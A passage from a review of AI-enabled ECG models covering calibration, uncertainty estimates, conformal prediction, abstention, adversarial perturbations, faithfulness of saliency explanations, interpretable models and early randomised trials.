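Many studies do not report calibration at all. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* found it in only 3 of 20.

### What recalibration recovers

Recalibration leaves the network alone and passes its output through a formula. The usual formulas work on the log-odds, L = log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at a probability of 50% and negative below it. Platt scaling fits an intercept a and a slope b to labelled patients:

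corrected L = a + b × L

The intercept moves all the probabilities up or down, and a slope below 1 makes them less extreme. Temperature scaling divides L by a single number, T. This can correct a model whose probabilities are too extreme in both directions, but it cannot correct probabilities that are all too high or all too low. For example, a temperature that turned 40% into 5% would also turn 60% into 95%.

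Ozek and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to their internal validation patients and applied it to the external ones. The average predicted probability fell from 28.4% to 8.6%, and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.061. After the team converted the cut-off to the new scale, the model flagged the same patients. The external sites were in the same three health systems, so the correction might not work as well at an unrelated hospital.

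In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) applied EchoNext-Mini, a public model from Columbia University's hospital in New York, to 45,878 patients in Boston. The model gives one probability for any structural heart disease and eleven more for particular conditions. The overall probability was close to correct, but the other eleven were all much too high. These eleven were also too high on the model's own test set from New York, so the move to Boston was not the main cause.

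The researchers compared two corrections. Platt scaling needed labels from Boston. The other correction, called a prior shift, needed only the share π of training patients with each condition:

corrected L = L + log[π/(1 − π)]

This undoes training that treated each condition as if half the patients had it. If π is 5%, a stated 40% becomes 3.4%.

| Condition | Prevalence in Boston | Average stated probability | Brier skill, uncorrected | Brier skill, prior shift | Brier skill, Platt scaling |
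|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVEF of 45% or less | 16.0% | 39.9% | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 40.4% | −3.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | −2.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | −28.96 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Any structural heart disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The prior shift removed most of the error without any local labels. It worked less well for conditions that were rarer in Boston than in the training data. For a weak right ventricle, the average corrected probability was still about 11%, almost twice the real prevalence. Even with local labels, the corrected probabilities for aortic stenosis were right on average but only slightly better than giving every patient the same 5.1% probability, with a skill of 0.05.

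Some models also need their calibration slope corrected. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG for Diastolic Dysfunction in Congenital Heart Disease* tested an AI-ECG model that estimates pressure on the left side of the heart. The model's calibration slope was 0.29, so the real differences in log-odds between patients were less than a third as large as the model predicted. Refitting brought the slope close to 1 but could not improve how the model ranked patients. The AUROC was only 0.54 in patients whose right ventricle pumps blood to the body.

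Refitting also needs enough patients with the disease. A Korean team's model for low LVEF kept its AUROC in Kenya (0.96, against 0.973 in the team's own cohort), but its cut-off did not carry over. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, recommend setting the cut-off on local data. They did not report calibration for their own screening study because only 32 of roughly 59,000 people had an LVEF of 40% or less. A hospital that screens healthy people could wait years for enough cases to fit a calibration slope, and might have to correct only the average predicted risk, which needs less data. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* describes a model that greatly overestimated the risk of atrial fibrillation in a low-risk group. Adjusting it to that group's overall rate removed much of the error.

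### Noisy recordings and missing examples

A well-calibrated probability of 50% can still have two different causes. The ECG may be too noisy to show the answer, or the network may have trained on too few patients like this one. Researchers call the uncertainty from noise aleatoric and the uncertainty from a lack of examples epistemic. A repeat recording may resolve the noise, but it will not help if the network has never trained on the patient's disease, which requires either more training data or a doctor's judgment.

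Researchers separate the two by comparing several answers to the same ECG. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Training forces their outputs to match on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that the training data contained too few similar examples. Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and Monte Carlo dropout avoids this by imitating an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but for this method they leave it on and run the network many times on the same input. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) describes a detector that processes each pulse recording 50 times at a dropout rate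 of one half.

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, give a formula for the disagreement:

disagreement = h(average of p) − average of h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The function h is largest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If two networks both return 0.5, h is 0.69 for the average and for each network, so the disagreement is 0 and all the uncertainty counts as noise. If they return 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but h is only 0.33 for each network. The disagreement is 0.37, more than half of the total uncertainty.

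Networks trained on the same hospital's data can all learn the same shortcut and make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that the answer is right. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout also do not guarantee accurate probabilities. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared the two methods on two heart-murmur detectors, using recordings with added noise. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 0.31 for ensembles and 0.33 for dropout on one detector, and 0.22 and 0.21 on the other. Both methods left large errors, and the choice between them changed the ECE by only one or two percentage points.

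The measure can also stop working on a new device. In *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, a study of muscle signals, uncertainty was close to its maximum for everyone whose recordings came from a different electrode position, so it did not distinguish the people whose signals the model classified well from the rest.

### Conformal prediction

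Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) sets out the standard version, split conformal prediction. It needs a finished model and a calibration set of labelled patients who were not in the training data. For each of these patients, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold the one in position

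k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate that the hospital will accept. For a new patient, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled ECGs and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.70, every label with a probability of at least 0.30 goes into the set. If a new ECG gets 0.62 for atrial fibrillation, 0.33 for atrial flutter and 0.05 for normal rhythm, the set is "atrial fibrillation or flutter". If another gets 0.94 for atrial fibrillation, the set has only that label.

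If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score for that patient's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. This guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

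The 90% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for each disease. If 95% of patients have a normal rhythm, a program that always returned "normal" would be right 95% of the time and miss every case of atrial fibrillation. Class-conditional conformal methods prevent this by computing a separate threshold for each label. *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12‐Lead ECGs* (Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues) applied a class-conditional method and two other conformal methods to a heart-attack model, and sorted patients into high risk, low risk and uncertain.

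The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky calibration set can give poor coverage, meaning that the prediction sets contain the right answer too rarely. Long-run coverage usually falls between about 83% and 95% with 99 calibration patients, and between about 88% and 92% with 999.

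A model can have good coverage, meaning that its prediction sets usually contain the correct answer, and still be useless. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reported close to 90% coverage for a yes-or-no question, but 72.7% of the sets contained both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors were in the other 27.3%. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of the definite answers were wrong.

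The guarantee fails when new patients differ from the calibration patients, because their scores are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. In the ECG example, a noisier machine might push the probability the model assigns to the correct rhythm below 0.30 for a quarter of patients. Coverage would then be 75%, and the hospital would not know this without new labels.

In tests outside cardiology, coverage fell when models were applied to data from a different hospital or device. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney-disease models met a 90% coverage target on patients from their original dataset, but coverage for all five was between 21% and 25% on patients from another hospital. Coverage fell much less in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain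 Shift*, from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from other devices.

As with calibration, the simplest repair is to recompute the threshold from local cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 1,000 images from an outside dataset and reached 90.2% coverage for a 90% target. Another option is to rely more on calibration cases that resemble the new patient. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports that such a method improved coverage by up to 20% over standard methods on recordings of brain activity.

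### When the software gives no answer

Doctors sometimes decline to interpret an ECG. In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, clinicians assigned no rhythm to 87 of 984 recordings, 85 of them because of noise. Software can also decline, either before the model runs, if the recording is poor or unlike the training data, or afterwards, if the model's answer is uncertain.

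A signal-quality check looks for faults such as a loose electrode or impossible voltages. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the commercial Mayo software on 1,820 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The software returned no answer for 57 of them, usually because the voltage was outside the accepted range. Among the other women, 53.2% of flags were correct. Counting every missing answer as an error would reduce that figure to 36%. This is a worst case, since a clinic could repeat the ECG, but it shows that missing answers for 3% of recordings can greatly change the measured accuracy of flags when the disease is uncommon.

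Detecting an unfamiliar disease in a clean ECG is harder than detecting an unusable recording. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of filter small enough for a wearable device. The best overall was a network trained to convert familiar ECGs into lists of numbers close to one fixed point. It scores a new ECG as more unusual the further its numbers are from that point. This filter separated unusable recordings from usable ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The researchers then removed one group of diseases at a time from the training data and tested whether the filters could detect the missing group. The best AUROC was 0.81 for thickened heart muscle but only 0.69 for heart attacks. A filter with an AUROC of 0.69 would pass many heart attack ECGs to a model that had never been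 trained on one.

In a 2026 study, Ibrahim and colleagues placed the filter in front of an ECG classifier and added noise to about a sixth of the recordings. They counted an ECG as correctly handled if the system classified a suitable one correctly or rejected an unsuitable one. The filter raised the share of correctly handled ECGs by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points. It also used less energy than an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, mainly because both need several classifier runs per recording. The researchers chose the rejection threshold that worked best on the test data, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain. Making the threshold too strict does harm because the filter rejects too many good recordings.

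The last option is to refer uncertain answers to a person, which can work very well when the certainty score is reliable. *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* describes a network that identifies which of 100 people an ECG belongs to, rather than making a diagnosis. Its certainty was above 95% in 49% of trials, and 98.8% of those matches were correct, compared with 60.3% of its other matches. With 1,000 people to choose from, it reached that certainty in only 29% of trials, but 98.7% of those matches were correct.

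The reported gains in diagnosis are smaller. *Deep Neural Networks for ECG-Based Pulse Detection during Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2019) used Monte Carlo dropout to withhold uncertain answers. Withholding 5% of all answers raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by just over 1 percentage point, and withholding 20% raised it by just over 4. In a department that records 500 ECGs a day, withholding 20% would leave 100 for staff to read. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* argues that studies should report this workload along with the accuracy on the remaining cases.

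A new setting can both increase the workload and reduce accuracy. In the skin study, the software accepted 32% of cases from familiar devices and was correct on 97.9% of them. From other devices, it accepted only 12% of cases and was correct on 93.0% of them.

Referring uncertain cases to a person helps only if that person judges them better than the model does. *Selective classification with machine learning uncertainty estimates improves ACS prediction* tested this idea on patients with a possible heart attack or a related emergency. Leaving out the model's uncertain cases also improved the accuracy of two scores that doctors already use for chest pain. Some patients are therefore hard to judge by any method, and may need another test more than another reader. They may also be sicker than average. In *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I with Metadata Integration*,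 uncertainty tended to be higher for abnormal rhythms, so leaving out uncertain cases may exclude many of the patients a model is meant to detect.

General-purpose language models rarely decline to answer, even when they should. *Benchmarking General Purpose Artificial Intelligence for Accessory Pathway Localisation on 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* tested several of them on 49 ECGs, where the task was to locate an extra electrical pathway and "unable to identify" was an allowed answer. The models seldom gave that answer, although their accuracy was poor. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may have made them more likely to produce an explanation anyway.

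### Small changes that flip the output

Researchers have changed a network's diagnosis by altering ECGs so slightly that a doctor sees the same trace. The alteration works because it is spread over the whole recording. A 12-lead ECG has 60,000 voltages, and for tiny changes a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of them. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and someone moves every voltage by 0.005 millivolts in whichever direction raises the sum, the log-odds rise by 60,000 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 3. That is enough to turn a probability of 18% into 82%. On standard ECG paper, each point moves by a twentieth of a millimetre, less than the thickness of the line. Doubling the change would give a probability of 99%, so a high stated confidence does not rule out an altered recording.

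Deliberate attacks of this kind are probably a minor risk in a hospital. The attacker needs the network's weights, or many chances to query it, and must also alter the digital recording before the software processes it. Anyone with that much access could more easily change the report. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the upward and downward changes nearly cancel out. A different filter setting is a more realistic concern, since it alters every heartbeat in the same way and the changes can add up. A hospital can check for this by running the same ECGs through the model with each filter setting its machines use and counting how many diagnoses change.

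## Can explanations show what a model relies on?

A hospital that knew which parts of an ECG a model uses could more easily look for weaknesses such as a dependence on filter settings. Several methods mark the parts of a recording that seem to have influenced the answer, but tests show that many of these methods are poor guides to what the network computed. Another option is to build the model from measurements that a doctor can check. Such models range from as accurate as black boxes, whose workings nobody can follow, to clearly less accurate, depending on the task.

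### What people want from an explanation

Developers want to use explanations to find a model's errors before it reaches patients, doctors want a reason for a particular answer, and researchers want to learn something new about the heart. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues point out in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) that these uses need different evidence. Only a study with doctors can show whether they benefit from an explanation of one patient's result. To check a model before use, developers need to know what it does across a group of patients.

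*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* gives an example of using explanations to find possible errors. Its saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image credited with the model's answer, highlighted the lower lungs, as expected, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. Sicker patients are more likely to have wires and tubes, so a network could use them as a shortcut. The maps alone cannot confirm this, which would require erasing the wires and checking whether the answers changed. For ECGs, researchers found the reliance on the recording device in PTB-XL by reweighting the test data, without using saliency maps.

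People have also learned from explanations. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes two pacemaker models that most cardiologists struggle to tell apart. Once a saliency map had marked the feature that distinguishes them, people found the task straightforward. In *ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure*, nearly all the most important points in the ECG fell in the 400 milliseconds before the main spike. The researchers then varied one wave at a time in synthetic ECGs and found that the model responded most to the height of the P wave, the small bump produced by the heart's upper chambers.

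### A sensible explanation can be wrong

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a doctor, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Suppose a map explaining a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation highlights where the P wave should be. A doctor would find this convincing because the P wave disappears in this condition, but the network may have relied on the uneven gaps between heartbeats instead.

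Researchers often treat a plausible map as evidence that a model is sound. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* describes a network that identifies which circuit in the heart is driving a fast atrial rhythm. The network's maps marked the activity of the upper chambers rather than the main spike. The paper concludes that this gives greater confidence in using the model, which follows only if the maps accurately show what the model relies on.

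*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) measures how well maps match the part of the ECG that guidelines use for each diagnosis, and makes no claim about faithfulness. When a map misses that part, the model may have ignored it, or the explanation method may have failed to show that the model used it.

### How the methods work

The simplest method, plain gradients, calculates how much the model's output would change if each voltage or pixel changed very slightly, and marks the places with the largest effect. SmoothGrad averages this result over several copies of the recording, each with added noise.

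Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, where each filter has produced a row of values along the ECG or a grid of values across the image. For each filter, the program calculates how strongly its values affect the output, on average, and uses the result as a weight:

importance at position t = Σ (weight of filter k × value of filter k at t), with negative totals set to 0

If two filters have values of 3 and 1 at some position and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the importance there is 1.3. The program then stretches the result to the length of the ECG or the size of the image, which makes the map coarse. If the network has shortened 5,000 samples to 40 positions, each position covers a quarter of a second, nearly three times the length of the main spike of a normal heartbeat.

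SHAP divides the credit for a model's answer among the parts of the input. A part's credit is the change in the output when that part is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a model returns 0.10 for a blank recording, 0.30 with only the P wave, 0.20 with only the main spike and 0.80 with both. The P wave adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.60 if it is added second, so its credit is 0.40. The spike's credit is 0.30, and together they account for the full rise of 0.70. A real ECG has far too many parts to try every order, so the software samples some of the orders or approximates the credit.

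LIME makes many altered copies of one ECG or image and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which parts were altered, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) criticises SHAP and LIME for usually treating the parts of an input as independent. In an ECG sampled 500 times a second, neighbouring samples are 2 milliseconds apart and almost equal. Replacing one sample with zero creates a notch that no heart produces, so the model's response may reflect the notch rather than the loss of information. Leaving out a single sample may also have no effect on the model's output, because its neighbours contain the same information. Some diagnoses also depend on the interval between two waves, which can't be measured from a single sample.

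The leads are not independent either. Wagner and colleagues note that only two of the six limb leads carry separate information, and the other four are calculated from them. A program that alters one limb lead alone therefore creates an ECG that no patient could have. Treating whole waves or segments across all leads as the parts reduces these problems but does not remove them.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

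One way to test an explanation method is to use it on a task with a known answer. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to measure the height of the P wave, the main spike or the T wave (the wave after the spike) in each lead. A faithful map should mostly mark the wave being measured. They tried two network designs on each of the three waves, and only plain gradients put the most weight on the right wave in all six experiments. Grad-CAM and two other methods tended to mark the main spike even when the network was measuring another wave. Those maps may not have been entirely wrong, since a network could use the spike to locate the other waves.

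*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. If the saliency map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that a method can also fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

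A deletion test removes the parts of the ECG that the map marks as most important and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop suggests that the model relied on those parts. But *Beyond Local Inspection* warns that the altered ECG may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Deleting unmarked parts of the same size provides a comparison.

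*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these tests on ECGs. The Utrecht team reduced each of 873,710 ECGs to one averaged heartbeat and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then compared 12 explanation methods.

The methods often produced different maps for the same ECG and network. Some closely related methods gave nearly identical maps, with a correlation of up to 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were low. Maps also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. This variation does not prove that the maps are unfaithful, because equally accurate networks may rely on different features. But a researcher trying to learn physiology from one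 network's map could reach a different conclusion with another network.

SmoothGrad did best on the deletion test, and Grad-CAM did best on the randomisation test. In the deletion test, the researchers took the 30% of each ECG that a method ranked most important and replaced it with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring points. The AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than chance, with SmoothGrad and to about 0.65 with plain gradients. It fell only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM, so the networks relied little on the points Grad-CAM had marked. When the researchers randomised the weights of an atrial fibrillation network, the Grad-CAM maps lost almost all resemblance to the originals, while the plain-gradient and SmoothGrad maps kept some. SmoothGrad finds points that the network relies on, but part of its pattern does not come from what the network learned.

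Other studies report better results. In *LightX3ECG* (2022), randomising the final layer left a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.18 between old and new maps, both for SHAP and for a version of Grad-CAM that treats each lead separately. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, which used Grad-CAM and a gradient-based method, removing the 20% of the signal rated most important cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for parts chosen at random. Written explanations can be tested in the same way. *DeepArrhythmia* generates a written reason for each heartbeat's label, and its developers altered the cited wave or interval in 160 beats. Accuracy fell, and they concluded from this that the reasons were at least partly faithful.

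A method that works for one network can therefore fail for another, and developers need to test it on their own model. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) provides free software that runs several kinds of explanation on the same ECG model and displays them side by side. In its atrial fibrillation example, four of six methods marked the P-wave region and two marked other parts. Jang and Jo take the agreement as a sign that the model uses the P wave. But the four methods include two forms of Grad-CAM and two that rely on plain gradients, so their results are not four independent pieces of evidence.

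Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of the ECG influenced the model. Arends and colleagues note that a marked T wave could mean that its height, shape or timing mattered. Concept testing can be more specific. Wagner and colleagues collected ECGs with a known feature, such as a wide main spike, and others without it. They found the direction in the network's internal values that best separated the two groups, then checked whether a small step in that direction raised the probability of a diagnosis. To detect a block in the left branch of the heart's wiring, both networks used the spike's width, which the saliency maps could not show clearly. The method can test only for features that someone has thought of, so it could miss an unexpected shortcut.

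### Counterfactual ECGs

A counterfactual explanation shows how an ECG would have to change to alter the model's prediction. Li and colleagues' UniCoMTE looks for a training ECG with the desired label and copies short pieces of it, each from one lead, into the patient's ECG until the prediction changes. It is designed to replace as few pieces as possible. In their test it replaced an average of 2.93 pieces, whereas SHAP produces thousands of separate values. UniCoMTE explains an existing network without altering it, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

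The program ran the model on the altered ECG, so the changed answer is the model's actual output. The effect may still be specific to one patient. To check this, the researchers took normal ECGs that the network had wrongly classified as abnormal, found a change that corrected the classification of one, and applied the same change to others with the same error. It corrected 43% to 58% of these, depending on the diagnosis, though each group had only 8 to 49 ECGs.

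Medical experts rated the explanations 3.69 out of 5 on average for clarifying the diagnostic criteria. Most of their ratings for three explanations of a slow heartbeat were "misleading" or "slightly misleading". One of the three altered ECGs had flat or distorted stretches. The other two still had a rate of about 50 beats a minute, which is too slow to be normal. Li and colleagues mostly blame such failures on poor recordings and inconsistent labels. For the two ECGs that stayed slow, the explanations may have been faithful and the network wrong. Developers should want to know if swapping a few pieces of an ECG makes a network call a slow heartbeat normal.

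Other programs generate the altered ECG from scratch. Jang and Jo's example raised the model's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.05% to 77% by shrinking the P wave and making the rhythm irregular. It also distorted the waves in ways that atrial fibrillation does not explain, so it is unclear which changes raised the prediction.

### Models built from parts a doctor can check

An interpretable model avoids the question of faithfulness because its formula is the explanation. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, built one from five standard ECG measurements: heart rate, the width and depth of the main spike in one chest lead, the height of the T wave in one limb lead, and the QT interval (from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave) corrected for heart rate. A doctor can measure the spike and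 check the calculation, in which each extra millisecond of spike width adds 0.0203 to the log-odds of an LVEF below 35%. A spike 60 milliseconds wider therefore multiplies the odds by 3.4 if the other measurements stay the same.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, began with a foundation model. They trained it on PTB-XL to give a probability for each of 71 standard ECG labels, such as atrial fibrillation or an old infarction. A second model converts each probability into a number of points using its own curve, then adds the points to those for age, sex and five routine measurements:

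log-odds of structural heart disease = constant + clinical terms + f₁(p₁) + f₂(p₂) + … + f₇₁(p₇₁)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first label and f₁ is its curve. A doctor can see how many points each label contributed.

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) compressed each averaged heartbeat into 80 numbers with an autoencoder, then used a linear formula to make the prediction from those numbers. Changing one number and reconstructing the heartbeat shows which aspect of its shape that number represents.

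| Target and test patients | Interpretable model | Its AUROC | Black-box AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVEF below 35%, Stanford | Five measurements | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| LVEF below 35%, Columbia | Five measurements | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| LVEF below 35%, UK Biobank | Five measurements | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Structural heart disease, Columbia | Additive model | 0.828 | 0.820 |
| Death within five years, Boston | Linear formula on 80 shape features | 0.76 | 0.87 |
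| Sex, Boston | Linear formula on 80 shape features | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that simpler models transfer better between sites, but only the UK Biobank result supports this. At Columbia, both models' scores fell by 0.06 and the network still scored higher. The researchers suspect that the network did poorly in the UK Biobank because of signal processing in the ECG machines, which would have little effect on measurements such as heart rate. They also trained a model on 555 automatic measurements, and it had an AUROC of 0.92 at Stanford. Although its inputs are named measurements, the model combines them through 6,350 cut-offs, which is too many for anyone to follow.

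The additive model's lead of 0.008 could be due to chance, and the comparison was with EchoNext-Mini, Columbia's small public model. The additive model's explanation is also incomplete, because the 71 probabilities it uses come from a transformer. A doctor can confirm atrial fibrillation by reading the ECG, but if the probability of an old infarction rises from 2% to 6% on an ECG that looks normal, the doctor can't tell what caused the rise.

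Patlatzoglou and colleagues' results show where accuracy is lost. A network predicting death within five years had an AUROC of 0.87 with the full 10-second ECG, 0.84 with one averaged heartbeat and 0.81 with a reconstruction of that heartbeat from the compressed numbers. Replacing the network with a linear formula lowered the AUROC to 0.76. Part of the loss may be harmless, because compression removes details such as pacemaker spikes and muscle noise, which a network could use as shortcuts.

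For images, the equivalent is a measurement that a doctor can see. If software outlines the left ventricle and calculates the LVEF from the outline, a doctor can spot and correct an outline that cuts off part of the chamber. Kao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification*, describe a model that outlines the ventricle with a Dice score of 0.912 on Stanford's EchoNet-Dynamic videos. They report that it significantly outperformed several deep networks trained on the same data. The model also sorts patients into three LVEF categories with 94.3% accuracy. It predicts the category separately instead of calculating it from the outline, so a correct outline does not guarantee a correct category. A hospital could also calculate the LVEF from the outline and have a doctor review any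 patient whose calculated LVEF falls outside the predicted category.

### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

In the most careful experiments, explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a saliency map. When the map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. Yet in another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and clarity.

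The type of explanation and the doctor's experience also affect how much explanations help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that marked image features than with ones that showed similar examples. In another experiment, less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations but experts did not.

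Trust is a poor substitute for accuracy as a measure of success. A good explanation should make doctors more confident when the model is right and less confident when it is wrong, but a questionnaire about overall trust cannot separate these effects. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found a significant link between explanations and greater trust in four of seven imaging studies, but this does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

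There is even less evidence for ECGs. Arends and colleagues report that clinicians in one study rated saliency maps for heart attacks at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that such maps usually reassure doctors without changing treatment. In *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) call for randomised studies in which some doctors get only the model's answer and others also get an explanation. These studies would measure accuracy, whether the doctors' confidence was justified, and how often they overruled the model's mistakes.

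### Interpretable by design, or thoroughly tested?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, not black boxes with explanations added afterwards. The faithfulness tests support her objection to added explanations. Some faults are also easier to find in an interpretable model. Hughes and colleagues point out that a hospital can monitor a few named measurements for unexpected changes more easily than raw signals. Lucki, Lucka and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology* that the American Heart Association has also stressed the need for explainable AI.

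The opposing view is that thorough testing is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before researchers worked out its mechanism. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that rigorous validation may be the better standard where accuracy matters most, because requiring models to be interpretable may always make them somewhat less accurate. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a study of 23 clinicians in England, found that participants valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate.

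For an ECG model, one good trial is weaker evidence about other hospitals than it is for a drug. A tablet contains the same substance everywhere, but the model receives different inputs when the ECG machine or its filter changes. Testing therefore has to continue after a hospital starts using the model.

The two positions are hardest to reconcile when a model detects a condition that no doctor can see on an ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* considers interpretability especially important for such conditions, but saliency maps are also hardest to check for them. A doctor who doubts a flag for atrial fibrillation can look at the ECG. With a low LVEF, no one knows exactly where the signs should be, so a doctor can't judge whether a saliency map is plausible.

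Hughes and colleagues' results partly support Rudin's side even here. Five familiar ECG measurements reached an AUROC of 0.86, so they captured much of the supposedly invisible signal. The height of the T wave in lead aVR, which doctors often ignore, reached 0.77 alone. But the network's 0.94 suggests that the ECG contains information those five measurements miss. For screening, a hospital can reasonably use that information without understanding it, because an echocardiogram will confirm or reject each flag.

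No scan can confirm a prediction that a patient will die within five years. In Patlatzoglou and colleagues' test, the interpretable models also predicted these deaths much less accurately than the network did. A high score from the network could justify closer follow-up, but unless a trial had shown that patients benefit when doctors act on such scores, it would be a weak reason to implant a device or withhold treatment.

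## What have randomised trials shown?

Acting on a model's score may help a patient, make no difference or do harm. To find out which, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors received the score with patients whose doctors did not. In a randomised trial, chance decides who is in which group, so the groups are alike on average in age, illness and everything else, and a difference too large to be chance must come from the tool. Trials have shown that AI-ECG leads doctors to find more people with a low LVEF, and one trial of a different ECG model found fewer deaths. Most other trials measured time, tests or agreement between readers, which are only indirectly related to patients' health.

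### The main AI-ECG trials

The table covers six trials from reviews by Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, 2025) and by Lin and colleagues.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, 2021 | 22,641 at US clinics | New LVEF of 50% or less within 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% | Odds ratio 1.32 (1.08–1.61) |
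| Inpatient trial, 2025 | 13,631 in Taiwan | New LVEF of 50% or less within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11–2.03) |
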